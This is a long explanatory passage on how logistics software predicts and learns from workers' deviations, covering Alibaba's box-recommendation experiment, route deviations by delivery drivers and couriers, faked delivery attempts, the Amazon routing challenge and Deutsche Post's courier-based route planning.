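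The model can predict whether a worker would switch boxes without identifying the reason or judging whether the switch was right. An order with a wrongly measured lamp and an order with twelve awkward items can both receive a larger box because workers have often switched on similar orders. Predicting switches is much easier than judging them, because the records always show whether a worker rejected the recommended box.

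### The field experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the new algorithm by randomly assigning orders to it or to Alibaba's original algorithm. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages from 27 August to 9 September 2018, according to an earlier version of the paper.

The main comparison covers only targeted packages, which are those the model expected to cause a switch. In the control group, these packages kept their original recommendation. Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of them, about five times the usual rate of deviation, so the model was reasonably good at finding difficult packages. It was still wrong about the other 70.5%, for which workers did not switch to a larger box.

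The new algorithm lowered the switching rate for targeted packages by 5.7 percentage points, or about a fifth, to 23.8%. Some of this fall could have occurred without any change in the boxes workers used. If a packer always uses the medium box for a certain order, the same choice changes from a deviation to adherence when the software starts recommending the medium box instead of the small one. A company could therefore raise its adherence rate substantially by recommending whatever staff already do.

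The effect on packing time is therefore better evidence that the redesign helped. Targeted packages took 4.5% less time to pack on average under the new algorithm. Recommending the larger box at the start saves packers from partly filling the small box, giving up and starting again. If the whole saving came from the 5.7% of packages on which workers no longer switched boxes, each avoided switch would have to save 79% of the average packing time. That is possible if packers nearly finish before giving up, but more likely some of the saving came from packages that workers would otherwise have squeezed into the smaller box.

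Random assignment should make the orders in both groups equally hard on average. The researchers randomised orders instead of people, so the same packer could handle both kinds, which makes a difference in skill between two teams an unlikely explanation for the result. However, experience with one kind of recommendation could affect how packers responded to the other. A packer who began to trust the software after receiving roomier boxes might also have switched boxes less often on control orders, making the measured effect too small.

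The saving for the whole warehouse is smaller than 4.5%. If workers deviated at their usual rate of 5.8% during the experiment, targeted packages made up at most about a fifth of the total. At a switching rate of 29.5%, that fifth would already account for all the deviations. Even if a targeted package took twice as long to pack as any other, the redesign would have saved about 1.5% of all packing time.

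### When the larger box pays

Recommending a larger box has different effects depending on what the packer would have done otherwise. If the packer would have switched anyway, the new recommendation uses no extra cardboard and saves the wasted attempt. If the packer would have managed with the smaller box, the company pays for a larger one that it did not need. Let p be the probability of a switch, s the labour cost of a wasted attempt, and c the extra cost of the larger box. The larger box pays on average when

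p × s > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + s)

Suppose labour costs 20 cents a minute and a wasted attempt takes 45 seconds, so s is 15 cents. If the larger box costs 5 cents more, the break-even probability of a switch is 5/20, or 25%. Recommending the larger box for a package with a 40% chance of a switch saves an expected 6 cents in labour and adds 3 cents in cardboard. For a package with a 5.8% chance, it saves less than 1 cent and adds nearly 5, so the software should not recommend larger boxes for every order.

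The break-even point depends heavily on the costs, which are hypothetical here:

| Extra cost of the larger box | Labour cost of a wasted attempt | Recommend the larger box if the chance of a switch is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 15 cents | 12% |
| 5 cents | 15 cents | 25% |
| 5 cents | 7.5 cents | 40% |
| 15 cents | 15 cents | 50% |

A larger box uses more cardboard and filler and takes up more room in a van, which raises fuel consumption. *More than empty space*, an article by the software company Ergon about packing at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus, describes oversized boxes as the number one cause of customer complaints. A warehouse that counts only its own cardboard and wages will recommend larger boxes too often if the other drawbacks fall on the delivery company and the customer.

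The formula also assumes that every packer accepts the larger box and that a roomy box takes as long to pack as a tight one. Neither seems to have held at Alibaba, where workers still switched on 23.8% of targeted packages. With the costs in the first example, recommending a larger box for each of 1,000 targeted packages would prevent 57 switches and save $8.55 in wasted attempts. But it would also move 705 orders from the smaller box to the larger one, which would add $35.25 in costs. On these figures, the redesign would lose money if avoiding switches were its only benefit.

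The calculation also has to include the time saved on the other packages. If an average targeted package takes three minutes, a 4.5% reduction saves about 8 seconds, worth 2.7 cents. Over 1,000 packages, the company saves $27 in labour after accounting for the wasted attempts. This would cover the extra cardboard only if the larger box cost no more than about 3.8 cents extra. A company that wants to copy the redesign needs to measure both packing time and material cost, because the switching rate alone isn't enough to determine whether the change saves money.

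Published estimates suggest that recommending larger boxes saved Alibaba money, although they differ on how. Miller puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year and notes that the cost of boxes may rise, but that fewer delays save more. Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time*, about the same research, gives more than $3 million and reports lower material costs. Material costs rise when a packer would have managed with the smaller box, but they could fall if frustrated packers tend to grab a box much larger than necessary and a recommendation for the next size up prevents this. Both totals are projections from a short experiment and were made before the paper was published.

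### What the redesign gives up

Switching to a larger box takes extra time, but it also suggests that the recommendation may be wrong. If twenty packers reject the small box for the same lamp, the warehouse has good reason to measure the lamp again. Once the software recommends a larger box in advance, those switches mostly stop and nobody has a reason to check. The warehouse then relies on the model to keep predicting the problem in every future order with the lamp. It could avoid this by looking for products that often appear in targeted packages and measuring them before it changes any recommendations.

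The redesign also makes the model harder to update. With the original algorithm, the company could see from every order whether a worker would accept the tighter box. It no longer learns this for targeted packages, so it would not notice if packers became more skilful or a supplier made its packaging smaller. This is the selective labels problem again, but the company can easily solve it by still sending the original recommendation for a small random share of targeted packages and using the results to retrain the model.

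Without such a check, repeated retraining could keep increasing box sizes even if no packer intended it. Workers still wanted a larger box for 23.8% of targeted packages after the redesign. If the company retrained the model on those records and recommended a larger box whenever the predicted chance of a switch was above 20%, many of the same orders would go up another size. Each further increase would need the same cost calculation as the first.

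### Could packers learn to provoke larger boxes?

Packers may have a reason to get the model to recommend larger boxes. A roomy box is quicker to fill, and the packer does not pay for the cardboard. If their earnings depend on how many packages they finish, they would gain from training the model to predict that they will reject tight boxes.

One packer would have little influence on a model trained on everybody's records, because each of the 757 workers contributes about 0.13% of the data if they handle similar numbers of orders. A shared habit would matter more. Suppose the threshold is 25% and workers currently reject the small box for 20 in every 100 orders of a certain type. If they began rejecting it for 6 more, a retrained model would recommend the larger box for all 100. The risk would also grow if the model made separate predictions for each packer, because each packer's switches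 would then directly affect the boxes they receive.

The 2018 experiment cannot show whether packers would learn to switch boxes in order to get larger ones recommended later. It lasted two weeks, which gave packers little time to discover that their switches affect later recommendations, and the switches could not have had any effect unless the researchers retrained the model during those weeks. A longer trial could introduce the new algorithm at different warehouses on different dates and track the switching rate for packages that the software does not target. If packers were learning to influence the recommendations, that rate should rise after the model is first retrained.

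A company could also compare packers who receive identical orders. If most of them fit the same three items into the small box in a normal time, but one packer often switches to a larger box, the reason is probably that person's skill or preference, not a fault in the recommendation. The company might then offer that packer training. But the packer might also be right, for example if the tightly packed boxes arrived damaged more often.

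### Use of the idea elsewhere

Sun and colleagues suggest that the same approach could improve other processes in logistics and operations. Later researchers have used parts of it. Stratman, Boutilier and Albert (2024), in *Decision-Aware Predictive Model Selection for Workforce Allocation*, also use machine learning to predict how workers will behave, but they use the predictions to assign workers to tasks. In a warehouse, this could mean giving orders that fit tightly in their boxes to packers who are good at packing them, instead of giving everybody larger boxes. *Human-Centric Order Picking* uses predictions of performance in assigning robots at a robotic fulfilment centre.

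The best information for predicting a deviation may differ between settings. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) models when a person will accept or reject an algorithm's advice, and cites earlier evidence that this depends largely on the person's confidence in their own decisions. A model for packers can probably predict deviations well from the contents of the order, because almost anyone finds a tight box awkward, while a model for experts may need more information about the individual.

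Other work develops the theory. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* bases the design of a recommendation on how it will affect the person's decision, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* calculates which advice is best when people will follow only some of it. Some routing software is similarly designed to predict which sequence of stops a driver will prefer. None of this work repeats the box experiment at another company, so the evidence that the method saves time in packing still comes only from Alibaba.

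Some retailers have instead bought machines that make boxes to fit each order. Packsize, which sells such machines, surveyed 80 customers and found that filler fell by 82% and shipping costs by an average of 5%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Cutting Costs and Carbon*. A typical warehouse may gain less, since Packsize was reporting on its own product and surveyed companies that had chosen to buy it. Digitec Galaxus runs four machines that cut boxes to size, but Ergon notes that technical restrictions prevent them from handling every package. Stocking more box sizes would give packers a closer fit for the rest, but each additional size takes up space and makes the packers' work harder.

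## Delivery drivers who choose their own order of stops

A driver who visits a stop out of turn changes the trips that follow, whereas a packer's choice of box affects only one order. Estimates of the added distance or time vary widely. Drivers for a soft-drink company who changed the planned order added 2.6% to the distance on average, while parcel couriers in Shanghai took routes with a predicted time 91% above that of the best route. The Shanghai couriers may well have chosen worse routes, but the studies' different measures and benchmarks probably explain a good part of the gap.

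### Planned routes at a soft-drink company

Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, compared the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 trips in Mexico and the United States over one year. The company's software planned each trip to minimise distance and travel time. Crews received the plan at the start and got no further instructions on the road.

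| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Average stops per trip | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Trips that departed from the planned order | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Planned legs not driven, on those trips | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| Extra straight-line distance, on those trips | 12.1% | 1.7% |

Across both countries, drivers departed from the plan on 75% of trips. Later papers, including the one by Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul on Shanghai, cite this as 75% of deliveries, which overstates how often drivers deviated. A trip counts as a departure if the driver makes even one change, and swapping two neighbouring stops breaks three planned legs: the drive to the pair, the drive between them and the drive away. Combining the figures in the table suggests that drivers followed nearly 60% of all planned legs.

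Drivers were more likely to deviate when a trip had more customers or covered more ZIP codes, and their deviations on such trips added proportionally more distance. The customers' location was another strong predictor. Using these and similar facts, Li and Phillips could predict whether a trip would deviate with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States. Always guessing "deviates" would have been right about 80% of the time in the United States, while the same kind of guess would have been right only 54% of the time in Mexico, so the model added much more there. A ZIP code can help predict a deviation without explaining it, since it could reflect traffic, parking, customers' habits or the way one depot trains its crews.

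Li and Phillips concluded that the deviations added no economic value. Their distance figures support this for Mexico, where a deviating trip would have been about 9 km longer if road distance grew in the same proportion as straight-line distance. In the United States, it would have been about 2 km longer, on a trip of 107 km. A driver could easily make up the extra driving time by avoiding one queue or arriving when a shop was ready to unload, and straight-line distance does not measure either benefit. Early in the project, Li and Phillips noted that companies often lack the tools to include congestion and customers' time windows in their plans.

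### Choosing the next stop in Shanghai

The Shanghai study uses *LaDe* (2023), a public dataset from Cainiao, whose packing software the previous section described. The dataset spans five Chinese cities, and its Shanghai part covers nearly 1.5 million deliveries by 1,733 couriers over six months. It contains the place and time of each delivery but no planned route, so Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul had to construct one.

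They first estimated the travel time for every possible trip between two stops by dividing road distance, taken from a public map, by predicted speed. They predicted speed from the two locations, the hour and the day of the week, using a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The median speed was only 2.9 km/h, slower than walking, because it includes the time a courier spends at the door after stopping the vehicle.

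They used these times to solve the travelling salesman problem for 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, without requiring a return to the start (longer routes took too long to solve). They solved it again after every delivery, from the courier's current location, so a courier who makes a poor choice early on can still adhere to the benchmark for the rest of the day.

On average, couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two packages left and below 30% with 14 or more, although picking at random among 14 packages would match the computed stop only 7% of the time. The couriers' rate hardly varied with the time of day or their experience.

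To find out what attracted couriers to a stop, the researchers fitted the logit choice rule to 354,190 decisions. Being the computed next stop made an option 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical one. A stop 1% farther away was about 1.3% less likely to be chosen, while a stop with a 1% longer predicted time was only 0.3% less likely. Couriers also favoured stops on the outer edge of the remaining area, perhaps because this shrinks the area they still have to cover. The estimates imply that the computed stop loses its advantage once its distance and predicted time are both about 37% greater than those of an alternative.

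The preference for nearby stops was strongest on long routes. With many packages left, the computed stop lost its advantage once it was 32% farther away than the alternative, but near the end of a route it had to be more than twice as far. For a courier with 15 addresses left, going somewhere close is an obvious way to make a good enough choice. Couriers also preferred nearby stops more strongly between 5 and 7 p.m., perhaps because traffic made distant deliveries less certain. But this had little effect on adherence. One of the paper's models implies that the computed stop was slightly less attractive during rush hour, while in another, adherence was slightly higher.

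### How the nearest stop can cost time

Suppose a courier has five stops left in a grid of streets where each block takes one minute to drive. The courier does not have to return afterward.

| Stop | Position relative to the courier |
|---|---|
| A | 2 blocks east |
| B | 3 blocks west |
| C | 4 blocks east, 1 north |
| D | 6 blocks east, 2 north |
| E | 3 blocks east, 5 north |

A courier who always drives to the nearest remaining stop visits them in the order A, C, D, E, B. The drives take 2, 3, 3, 6 and 11 minutes, or 25 in total. The best order is B, A, C, D, E, with drives of 3, 5, 3, 3 and 6 minutes, or 20 in total. The courier saves one minute on the first drive by starting with A, but ends the day with an 11-minute drive to B.

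By the Shanghai study's method, this courier has an adherence rate of 50%. The courier makes four choices, since the last stop is forced. Going to A is a deviation, and so is going on to C, because the quickest route from A still goes back to B first. From C, the quickest route no longer goes back to B first, so the next two choices, D and then E, match the computed ones. The first deviation adds 4 minutes and the second adds 1. A courier could have the same adherence rate after two deviations that added almost no time, so a study needs to measure lost time separately.

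### Who loses most

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul measured the loss by dividing the predicted time of the route the courier took by the predicted time of the best route from the start.

| Routes | Median extra time | Mean extra time | At least as quick as the computed best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 91% | 6% |
| Couriers with more than 11 days' experience | 54% | 83% | 6% |
| Couriers with 11 days or less | 55% | 125% | 7% |
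| Short routes | 29% | 86% | 12% |
| Long routes | 80% | 97% | 0.2% |

(A few couriers could beat the "best" route because the program computed it with the speeds it expected at the start of the route, which then changed.)

For the typical route, length mattered a great deal and experience made almost no difference. The higher average for newer couriers comes from a small number of very bad routes. The worst 1% of their routes took at least 8.6 times as long as the computed best, compared with 4.4 times for other couriers. The measure of experience is also crude. It never exceeds about six months, the length of the dataset, so it apparently starts on the courier's first day in the data. Someone who had delivered in the same streets for ten years would then count as new for the first 11 days.

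### Is the computed route really the best?

The 91% figure depends on accurate predicted times, but couriers needed a median of 51% more time than the model predicted for the routes they took. The gap was largest on short trips between stops, which suggests that much of the extra time went on parking, stairs, lifts and waiting at doors. Couriers have to spend most of that time whatever order they choose.

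This inflates the percentage. If the best order for a route has a predicted time of 100 minutes, the median figures imply that the courier's own order has a predicted time of 154 minutes and an actual time of about 232. If the other 78 minutes would have been the same in any order, the best order would have taken 178 minutes, so the courier's order took 30% longer than the best one, not 54%. This calculation is rough because medians for thousands of routes do not describe any single route, but a 30% loss would still be large.

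The computed optimum probably also looks better than it is, because the program searches for the order with the lowest predicted time and so tends to select legs whose times the model has underestimated. The courier's route benefits less from these errors because nobody chose it for its low predicted time.

Errors in the predicted times could also make the preference for distance over time look stronger than it is. On new data, the speed model explained about 60% of the variation in its speed measure. If couriers know the true travel times and choose by them, distance will appear to matter more than predicted time, because it is related to the part of the true time that the prediction misses. And since the predicted time includes the wait at the door, a courier who sensibly ignores that wait when choosing an order will seem not to care about time.

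Short-sightedness is least plausible as an explanation for the choices couriers made with two packages left. With two stops and no return trip, visiting the nearer stop first is quickest, provided that the drive between them takes equally long in both directions. A courier who always goes to the nearest stop should therefore usually agree with the computed route. But couriers agreed with it only 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many of these deviations must have another cause, whether errors in the benchmark or facts missing from the dataset.

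Customers' opening hours could explain some departures from the planned route. In the example above, suppose stop B is an office that opens in 20 minutes. The planned route reaches B after 3 minutes, so the courier must wait or come back later. The order A, C, D, E, B reaches it after 25 minutes, and no other order finishes sooner. The records would be identical to those of the courier who drove to the nearest stop each time, so an analyst who didn't know the opening hours would count the same 5 minutes as lost.

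Parking is another reason drivers choose their own order. Bates, Friday and colleagues (2018), in *Transforming Last-Mile Logistics*, followed 25 delivery rounds in London and found that vans were parked 62% of the time. Drivers walked about 8 km per round and made an average of 37 vehicle stops to serve 72 addresses. They were mostly deciding where to park and which addresses to reach on foot from there, rather than how to order 72 separate drives. Delivery drivers spend an average of 5.8 minutes looking for each parking space in Seattle and 24 minutes in New York, according to research cited in *Urban context and delivery performance* (2024), which adds that route-planning tools largely ignore this. *Does Parking Matter?* (2021) modeled deliveries in two US counties and found that accounting for the search for parking when optimizing routes cut tour time by 48% on average. The effect in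 Shanghai could be much smaller if couriers there use vehicles that are easier to park.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found evidence against the idea that couriers chose longer routes to avoid traffic jams the model could not foresee. If they had, those routes should have gone better, relative to the model's predictions, than other routes did, but the researchers found no such relationship. Couriers' private information about traffic therefore probably explains little of the loss, though the finding does not address what they knew about customers and buildings.

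Couriers who are known to receive a suggested route may stay closer to it. Yu (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Couriers' Routing Behaviors in a Meal Delivery System*, studied the Chinese platform Meituan and found that deviations were common but most couriers' paths were close to the suggested ones. Meal couriers face a deadline for every order, which gives them a reason to use a planner that takes deadlines into account. One courier interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) followed the planned route because it usually kept deliveries on time. Another complained that the planner ignored obstacles on the ground and "only considers distance," a fault similar to the one the Shanghai study finds in couriers.

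The Shanghai paper suggests showing couriers only two or three good options for the next stop, which would prevent the worst choices and still leave them some control. Nobody has tested this. It might help a new courier with a long route, but it could also hide an office that is about to close for lunch. A company could reduce that risk by letting couriers open the full list.

### Comparing drivers with the plan they received

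*Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024), from Molde in Norway, avoids the biggest weakness of the Shanghai study because researchers can use it to count departures from an actual plan. It contains the stop sequences that a logistics company's routing software generated in two countries and the sequences drivers followed. It also identifies the driver and gives customers' time windows, so researchers can check whether the same driver deviates everywhere or only on certain routes, and whether a deviation helped to meet a time window. It does not solve the parking problem, and the distances are again straight lines.

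Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025), in *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, trained three types of neural network on more than 20,000 past routes, for use at a Norwegian logistics company. The networks predicted deviations 19% more accurately than existing methods. A company could use such predictions to give customers better arrival times without knowing why drivers deviate. To improve the plan, it would need to know which deviations were worth copying, because a model trained to imitate drivers reproduces their bad habits as well as their local knowledge.

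Predicting a driver's choice also requires knowing what else the driver could have chosen. A recorded route shows only the stops the driver made, in sequence. *ORBITER* (2026), which predicts a courier's next stop, therefore reconstructs which orders the courier had accepted but not yet completed at each moment. Without this step, an analyst may blame a courier for passing an address before the order for it existed. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023), which uses routes released by Amazon, proposes comparing the predicted sequence with the planned one to look for possible reasons for deviations.

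### Faked delivery attempts

Customers who follow a courier on a map sometimes assume a detour is cheating. One person interviewed for *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) saw a courier turn round and stop somewhere else, and concluded that the courier had added another order and was "playing tricks". The app did not show that platforms combine several orders in one trip, so the customer could not tell whether the courier was disobeying the software or following it.

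Some couriers cheat by reporting failed deliveries that they never attempted. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2025) studies this practice among delivery agents in India, who might enter "customer unavailable" without having gone to the address. The company lets agents choose their own route and order of stops but requires them to attempt every parcel. Unlike faking an attempt, visiting a customer last instead of first is therefore permitted and leaves the delivery record accurate.

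The study covers 852 agents in nine cities between June and November 2019. On an average day, an agent received 63 parcels, delivered 39, failed to deliver about 20 for genuine reasons, faked attempts on 2.7 and left the rest untouched. The company identified the faked attempts from the agent's location and phone calls to the customer. During the study period, 98% of agents faked at least one attempt.

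Money does not explain the faked attempts well, because agents earned a mostly fixed salary. They could have marked a parcel "not attempted", but managers questioned them about undelivered parcels every evening in front of their colleagues. Admitting that they had not attempted a delivery was certain to bring a reprimand, while a faked attempt might go unnoticed. Arora and colleagues argue that agents chose parcels that they expected to deliver easily the next day and whose customers were unlikely to complain. Consistent with this, agents took a median of 4.2 minutes to deliver a parcel on which they had previously faked an attempt, compared with 6.4 minutes for a new one.

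According to the main estimate, each extra fake reduces the next day's successful deliveries by 0.6, or 1.6%. Agents deliver slightly more previously faked parcels, but their first-time deliveries fall by more, apparently because they put their effort into clearing the faked ones.

A simple comparison of days with more and fewer faked attempts showed no such loss. The loss appeared only when the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that changes how often an agent fakes attempts but should not otherwise affect deliveries. They used how often the agent's colleagues had recently faked attempts. Agents faked less when their colleagues had faked more, which the researchers attribute to fear of closer scrutiny. But an agent who expects scrutiny may also work harder and deliver more parcels for that reason, in which case the 1.6% estimate is too high.

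Faking delivery attempts did more damage to the next day's deliveries when agents knew the area, and the researchers recommend moving agents with a history of faking to new areas. But those agents would then lose the use of their local knowledge. Bates and colleagues found that London carriers kept drivers on the same rounds so that they would learn efficient routes and get to know their customers. An agent who knows which customers won't complain probably also knows which ones are at home in the morning. Accepting "not attempted" as an answer might do less harm than moving agents, because it would remove one motive for lying and the company would learn which parcels its agents were avoiding.

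## Amazon's routing challenge and learning routes from drivers

If drivers often know better than the planner, a company can treat the routes they drive as examples of what its software should recommend. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, Amazon's drivers frequently deviated from computed routes because they knew which roads were hard to navigate, where to park and which stops went well together. In a public challenge in 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered $175,000 in prizes for software that could predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit a new set of stops.

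### What contestants had to predict

Amazon released 6,112 routes for training and kept another 3,072 for testing. Drivers completed all of them in 2018 in or around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*). The average training route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, with 4.5 hours spent serving customers and the rest travelling. The data include the driver's stop order, the travel time between every pair of stops, any delivery windows, and a code for each stop's planning zone.

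Amazon also labelled each training route as high, medium or low quality, using an undisclosed formula based on productivity, customer satisfaction, delivery defects and driver experience. It rated 2,718 routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. The test routes were all of high quality, so contestants had to imitate good routes.

A predicted route scores 0 if it matches the driven one exactly, and higher scores are worse. The score is the product of two measures of difference. One measures only how far the stops are out of sequence. The other is an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other and weights them by travel time. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore raises the score much less than swapping two at opposite ends of town.

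The score does not measure whether a route is quick, and a contestant who found a better route than the driver's would have lost points for it.

### Finishing one zone before the next

Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the challenge with the method described in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). They developed it on the 1,107 training routes that had a high rating and no undelivered packages. They first computed the quickest possible order of stops for each route and compared it with the driver's.

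| Order of stops | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.915 |
| Quickest possible | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Quickest that finishes each zone before starting the next | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
| Driven | 204 minutes | 0 |

The drivers' routes took 13% longer than the quickest ones, a much smaller gap than the median of 54% for the Shanghai couriers. The most obvious difference was that drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, while the quickest routes often did not. An average route covered 20 zones with about seven stops each.

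A small example shows why this habit takes extra time. A driver leaves a depot in a grid of streets where each block takes one minute to drive, and must return to the depot at the end.

| Stop | Zone | Position relative to the depot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 blocks east, 1 north |
| B | 1 | 2 blocks east, 1 south |
| C | 2 | 6 blocks east, 1 north |
| D | 2 | 6 blocks east, 1 south |

The quickest tour visits A, C, D and B in that order. The drives take 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3 minutes, or 16 in total, and the driver serves half of zone 1 on the way out and the other half on the way back. If the driver has to finish zone 1 first, the best order is A, B, D, C. The drives then take 3, 2, 4, 2 and 7 minutes, or 18 in total, so the zone rule adds 2 minutes.

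On the Amazon routes, following the rule adds an average of 6.4 minutes of travel time, or about 2.6 seconds per stop. The extra travel could easily be worthwhile, because if the depot loads the van zone by zone, a driver who keeps to the zones will spend less time searching for the next parcel. The travel times do not include this saving.

It is less clear that the rule came from the drivers. Amazon drew the zones, and drivers started from routes its software had computed. If those routes already went zone by zone, drivers may have just followed them, and some of what contestants learned from drivers may have come from Amazon's algorithm. Amazon never released the recommended routes, so nobody outside the company can check. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much their method reproduces drivers' behaviour and how much Amazon's planning.

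### The winning method

More than 220 teams entered and 45 reached the final round, according to Amazon Science's *Winning Last Mile Challenge team addresses problem of combining mathematical routes*. The contest allowed 12 hours of computing to learn from the training routes, enough to train a large neural network. The winning program used 109 seconds, because Cook and colleagues had found most of the patterns themselves by studying the routes, then added them as rules to a solver for the travelling salesman problem.

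The solver starts with a rough tour, removes three or four links, and reconnects the pieces in a different order. It keeps the new tour if it is quicker and its penalty for broken rules is no higher than before. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because a broken rule only adds a penalty, the solver can still produce a tour when two rules conflict.

Each rule brought the predictions closer to the driven routes:

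| Rules in the solver | Score on the 1,107 routes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Also finish each group of related zones | 0.038 |
| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.027 |
| Also go through each group in the order of its zone codes | 0.020 |

The groups come from the zone codes, which look like "A-2.1D". On one route, the driver went through the zones ending in 1D, 2D and 3D, then came back through 3C, 2C and 1C. The program picks a similar past route from the same depot with many of the same zones, and gives a high-quality route twice the weight of a low-quality one.

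The version that won the contest scored 0.0248 on the test routes, well ahead of the 0.0353 of the team in second place.

Cook and colleagues also tried requiring drivers to meet customers' delivery windows, but this made the predictions worse, raising their best model's score from 0.020 to 0.021. They calculated that the drivers had arrived too late at 647 of about 163,000 stops, nearly as many as on tours planned without the windows. The true number may differ because the calculation uses estimated times, but a company that copied these routes would also reproduce the late arrivals.

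The contest was also poorly suited to finding the knowledge Amazon had asked for. When Cook and colleagues gave their solver the driver's actual order of zones and let it choose the quickest way through each one, the score fell to 0.005, close to a perfect match. The score therefore measures almost nothing except the order of zones. Knowledge about parking, or about which stops to serve together, would mostly affect the order of neighbouring stops, where mistakes barely change the score. The training routes also contain few repeated stops or streets, so they offered little chance to learn what drivers do at a particular address.

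### Working backwards from routes to costs

An ordinary routing program starts with the cost of each drive and computes the best route. Inverse optimisation instead starts with the routes people drove and looks for costs or rules that would make those routes the best, or nearly so.

In the example with four stops, let q be the number of extra minutes the driver will accept to avoid returning to a zone. Choosing the 18-minute tour over the 16-minute one makes sense only if q is at least 2. On another day, the same driver returns to a zone because avoiding it would take 5 extra minutes, so q is at most 5. On a third day, the driver returns to a zone to save 1 minute. This implies that q is at most 1, so no value of q fits all three days.

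The usual solution is to choose the value that makes the driver's choices look least wasteful overall. For each route, the method calculates

suboptimality loss = cost of the driven route − cost of the cheapest route

where both costs include q for each return to a zone. If q is 3, the first two days have no loss and the third has a loss of 2. If q is 2, the third day's loss falls to 1 and the others stay at zero. Any value between 1 and 2 gives the same total loss of 1, and no value gives less.

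Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the Amazon routes in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*. Their model treats each zone as a single stop, so it always finishes a zone before leaving it. It starts with the distances between zones and subtracts a reward when the next zone belongs to the same group as the previous one. The method learns the size of this reward for each depot, then adjusts the travel costs between individual pairs of zones. After each estimate of the costs, it computes the lowest-cost route. If that route costs less than the driver's, the method adds a constraint that rules out the mistake as far as possible and estimates the costs again.

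| What the model uses | Score on the 3,072 test routes |
|---|---|
| Distances between zones | 0.063 |
| Distances and two levels of grouping | 0.057 |
| A learned cost for each pair of zones, no grouping | 0.057 |
| Both grouping and learned costs | 0.053 |

Two simple grouping rules improved the predictions about as much as learning a separate cost for every pair of zones. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between the larger groups 24–32% more often than drivers did, and with them, slightly less often.

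The final score is still more than twice that of the winning entry in 2021, but the method produces a short list of rules, each with a number for how much it matters, which a planner can read and question.

But the numbers can be misleading if the analyst leaves out something that matters to the driver. Holani and colleagues showed this with an artificial production planner that maximised financial return and never made more than five products at one factory. The method recovered both the goal and the limit when the limit was among the candidate rules. Without that candidate, it gave equal weight to three goals, although the planner had only one. Similarly, a driver who avoids a street because there is nowhere to park might appear to dislike crossing between two zones.

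### Staying close to the route a driver expects

Copying a driver's route exactly gives up any chance of improving it. Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, propose a compromise. A neural network first predicts the route a driver would take. A solver then looks for the cheapest route that does not differ too much from the prediction:

minimise: time + penalties for missing delivery windows

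subject to: difference between recommended and predicted route ≤ limit

The software recommends the predicted route when the limit is 0 and ignores the prediction when the limit is 1. The main measure of difference between routes is the Jaro distance, which is 0 for identical sequences and rises as more stops move far from their original position. On a route with seven customers, swapping the first two with the last two gives a distance of 0.30.

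Dieter and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 of the Amazon routes. Costs fell quickly as they raised the limit to about 0.15 and hardly fell after that, which suggests a company can get most of the benefit from modest changes. The total reduction ranged from about 4%, when missing a delivery window carried no penalty, to about 28% with the heaviest penalty. Most of the 28% must come from avoided penalties rather than saved working time, since the solver could save only about 4% when it was free to ignore the windows.

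These reductions are relative to the predicted routes, and the predictions were not very accurate. The network predicted the driver's next stop correctly 79% of the time, but a few early mistakes can put much of a long route out of order. The average distance between the predicted and driven routes was 0.31, about twice the recommended limit. Always going to the nearest stop in the current zone did almost as well, at 0.32. So a recommendation can be very close to the predicted route and still look strange to the driver.

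Dieter and colleagues expect drivers to accept a recommended route more readily when it resembles the one they would have chosen. This is plausible, but they say it remains speculation without field data.

### Deutsche Post's courier routes

Deutsche Post, part of the logistics group DHL, already plans its parcel routes in Germany from couriers' past behaviour. Arikan and Witt write in *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post* that the company's couriers know where to park, when to approach certain business customers, and which neighbours will take a parcel at what time of day. Collecting and updating all these facts would be almost impossible, so the company tries to learn their effects from the order of past deliveries.

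Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning*, explain that the software uses this history to derive precedence constraints, which require one stop to come before another. For example, if a courier nearly always delivers to a bakery before the school next door, the software can keep that order without being given the reason, and optimise the rest of the route around it. Deutsche Post uses the system for about 13,000 delivery districts and gives customers estimated delivery times for 1.6 million parcels a day.

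A company that delivers in the same districts every day can learn about individual addresses, which the Amazon contestants could hardly do. Arıkan and colleagues say the custom routes made accurate delivery windows and live tracking possible. They don't mention adherence or shorter routes in their summary of the results.

### Knowledge or habit?

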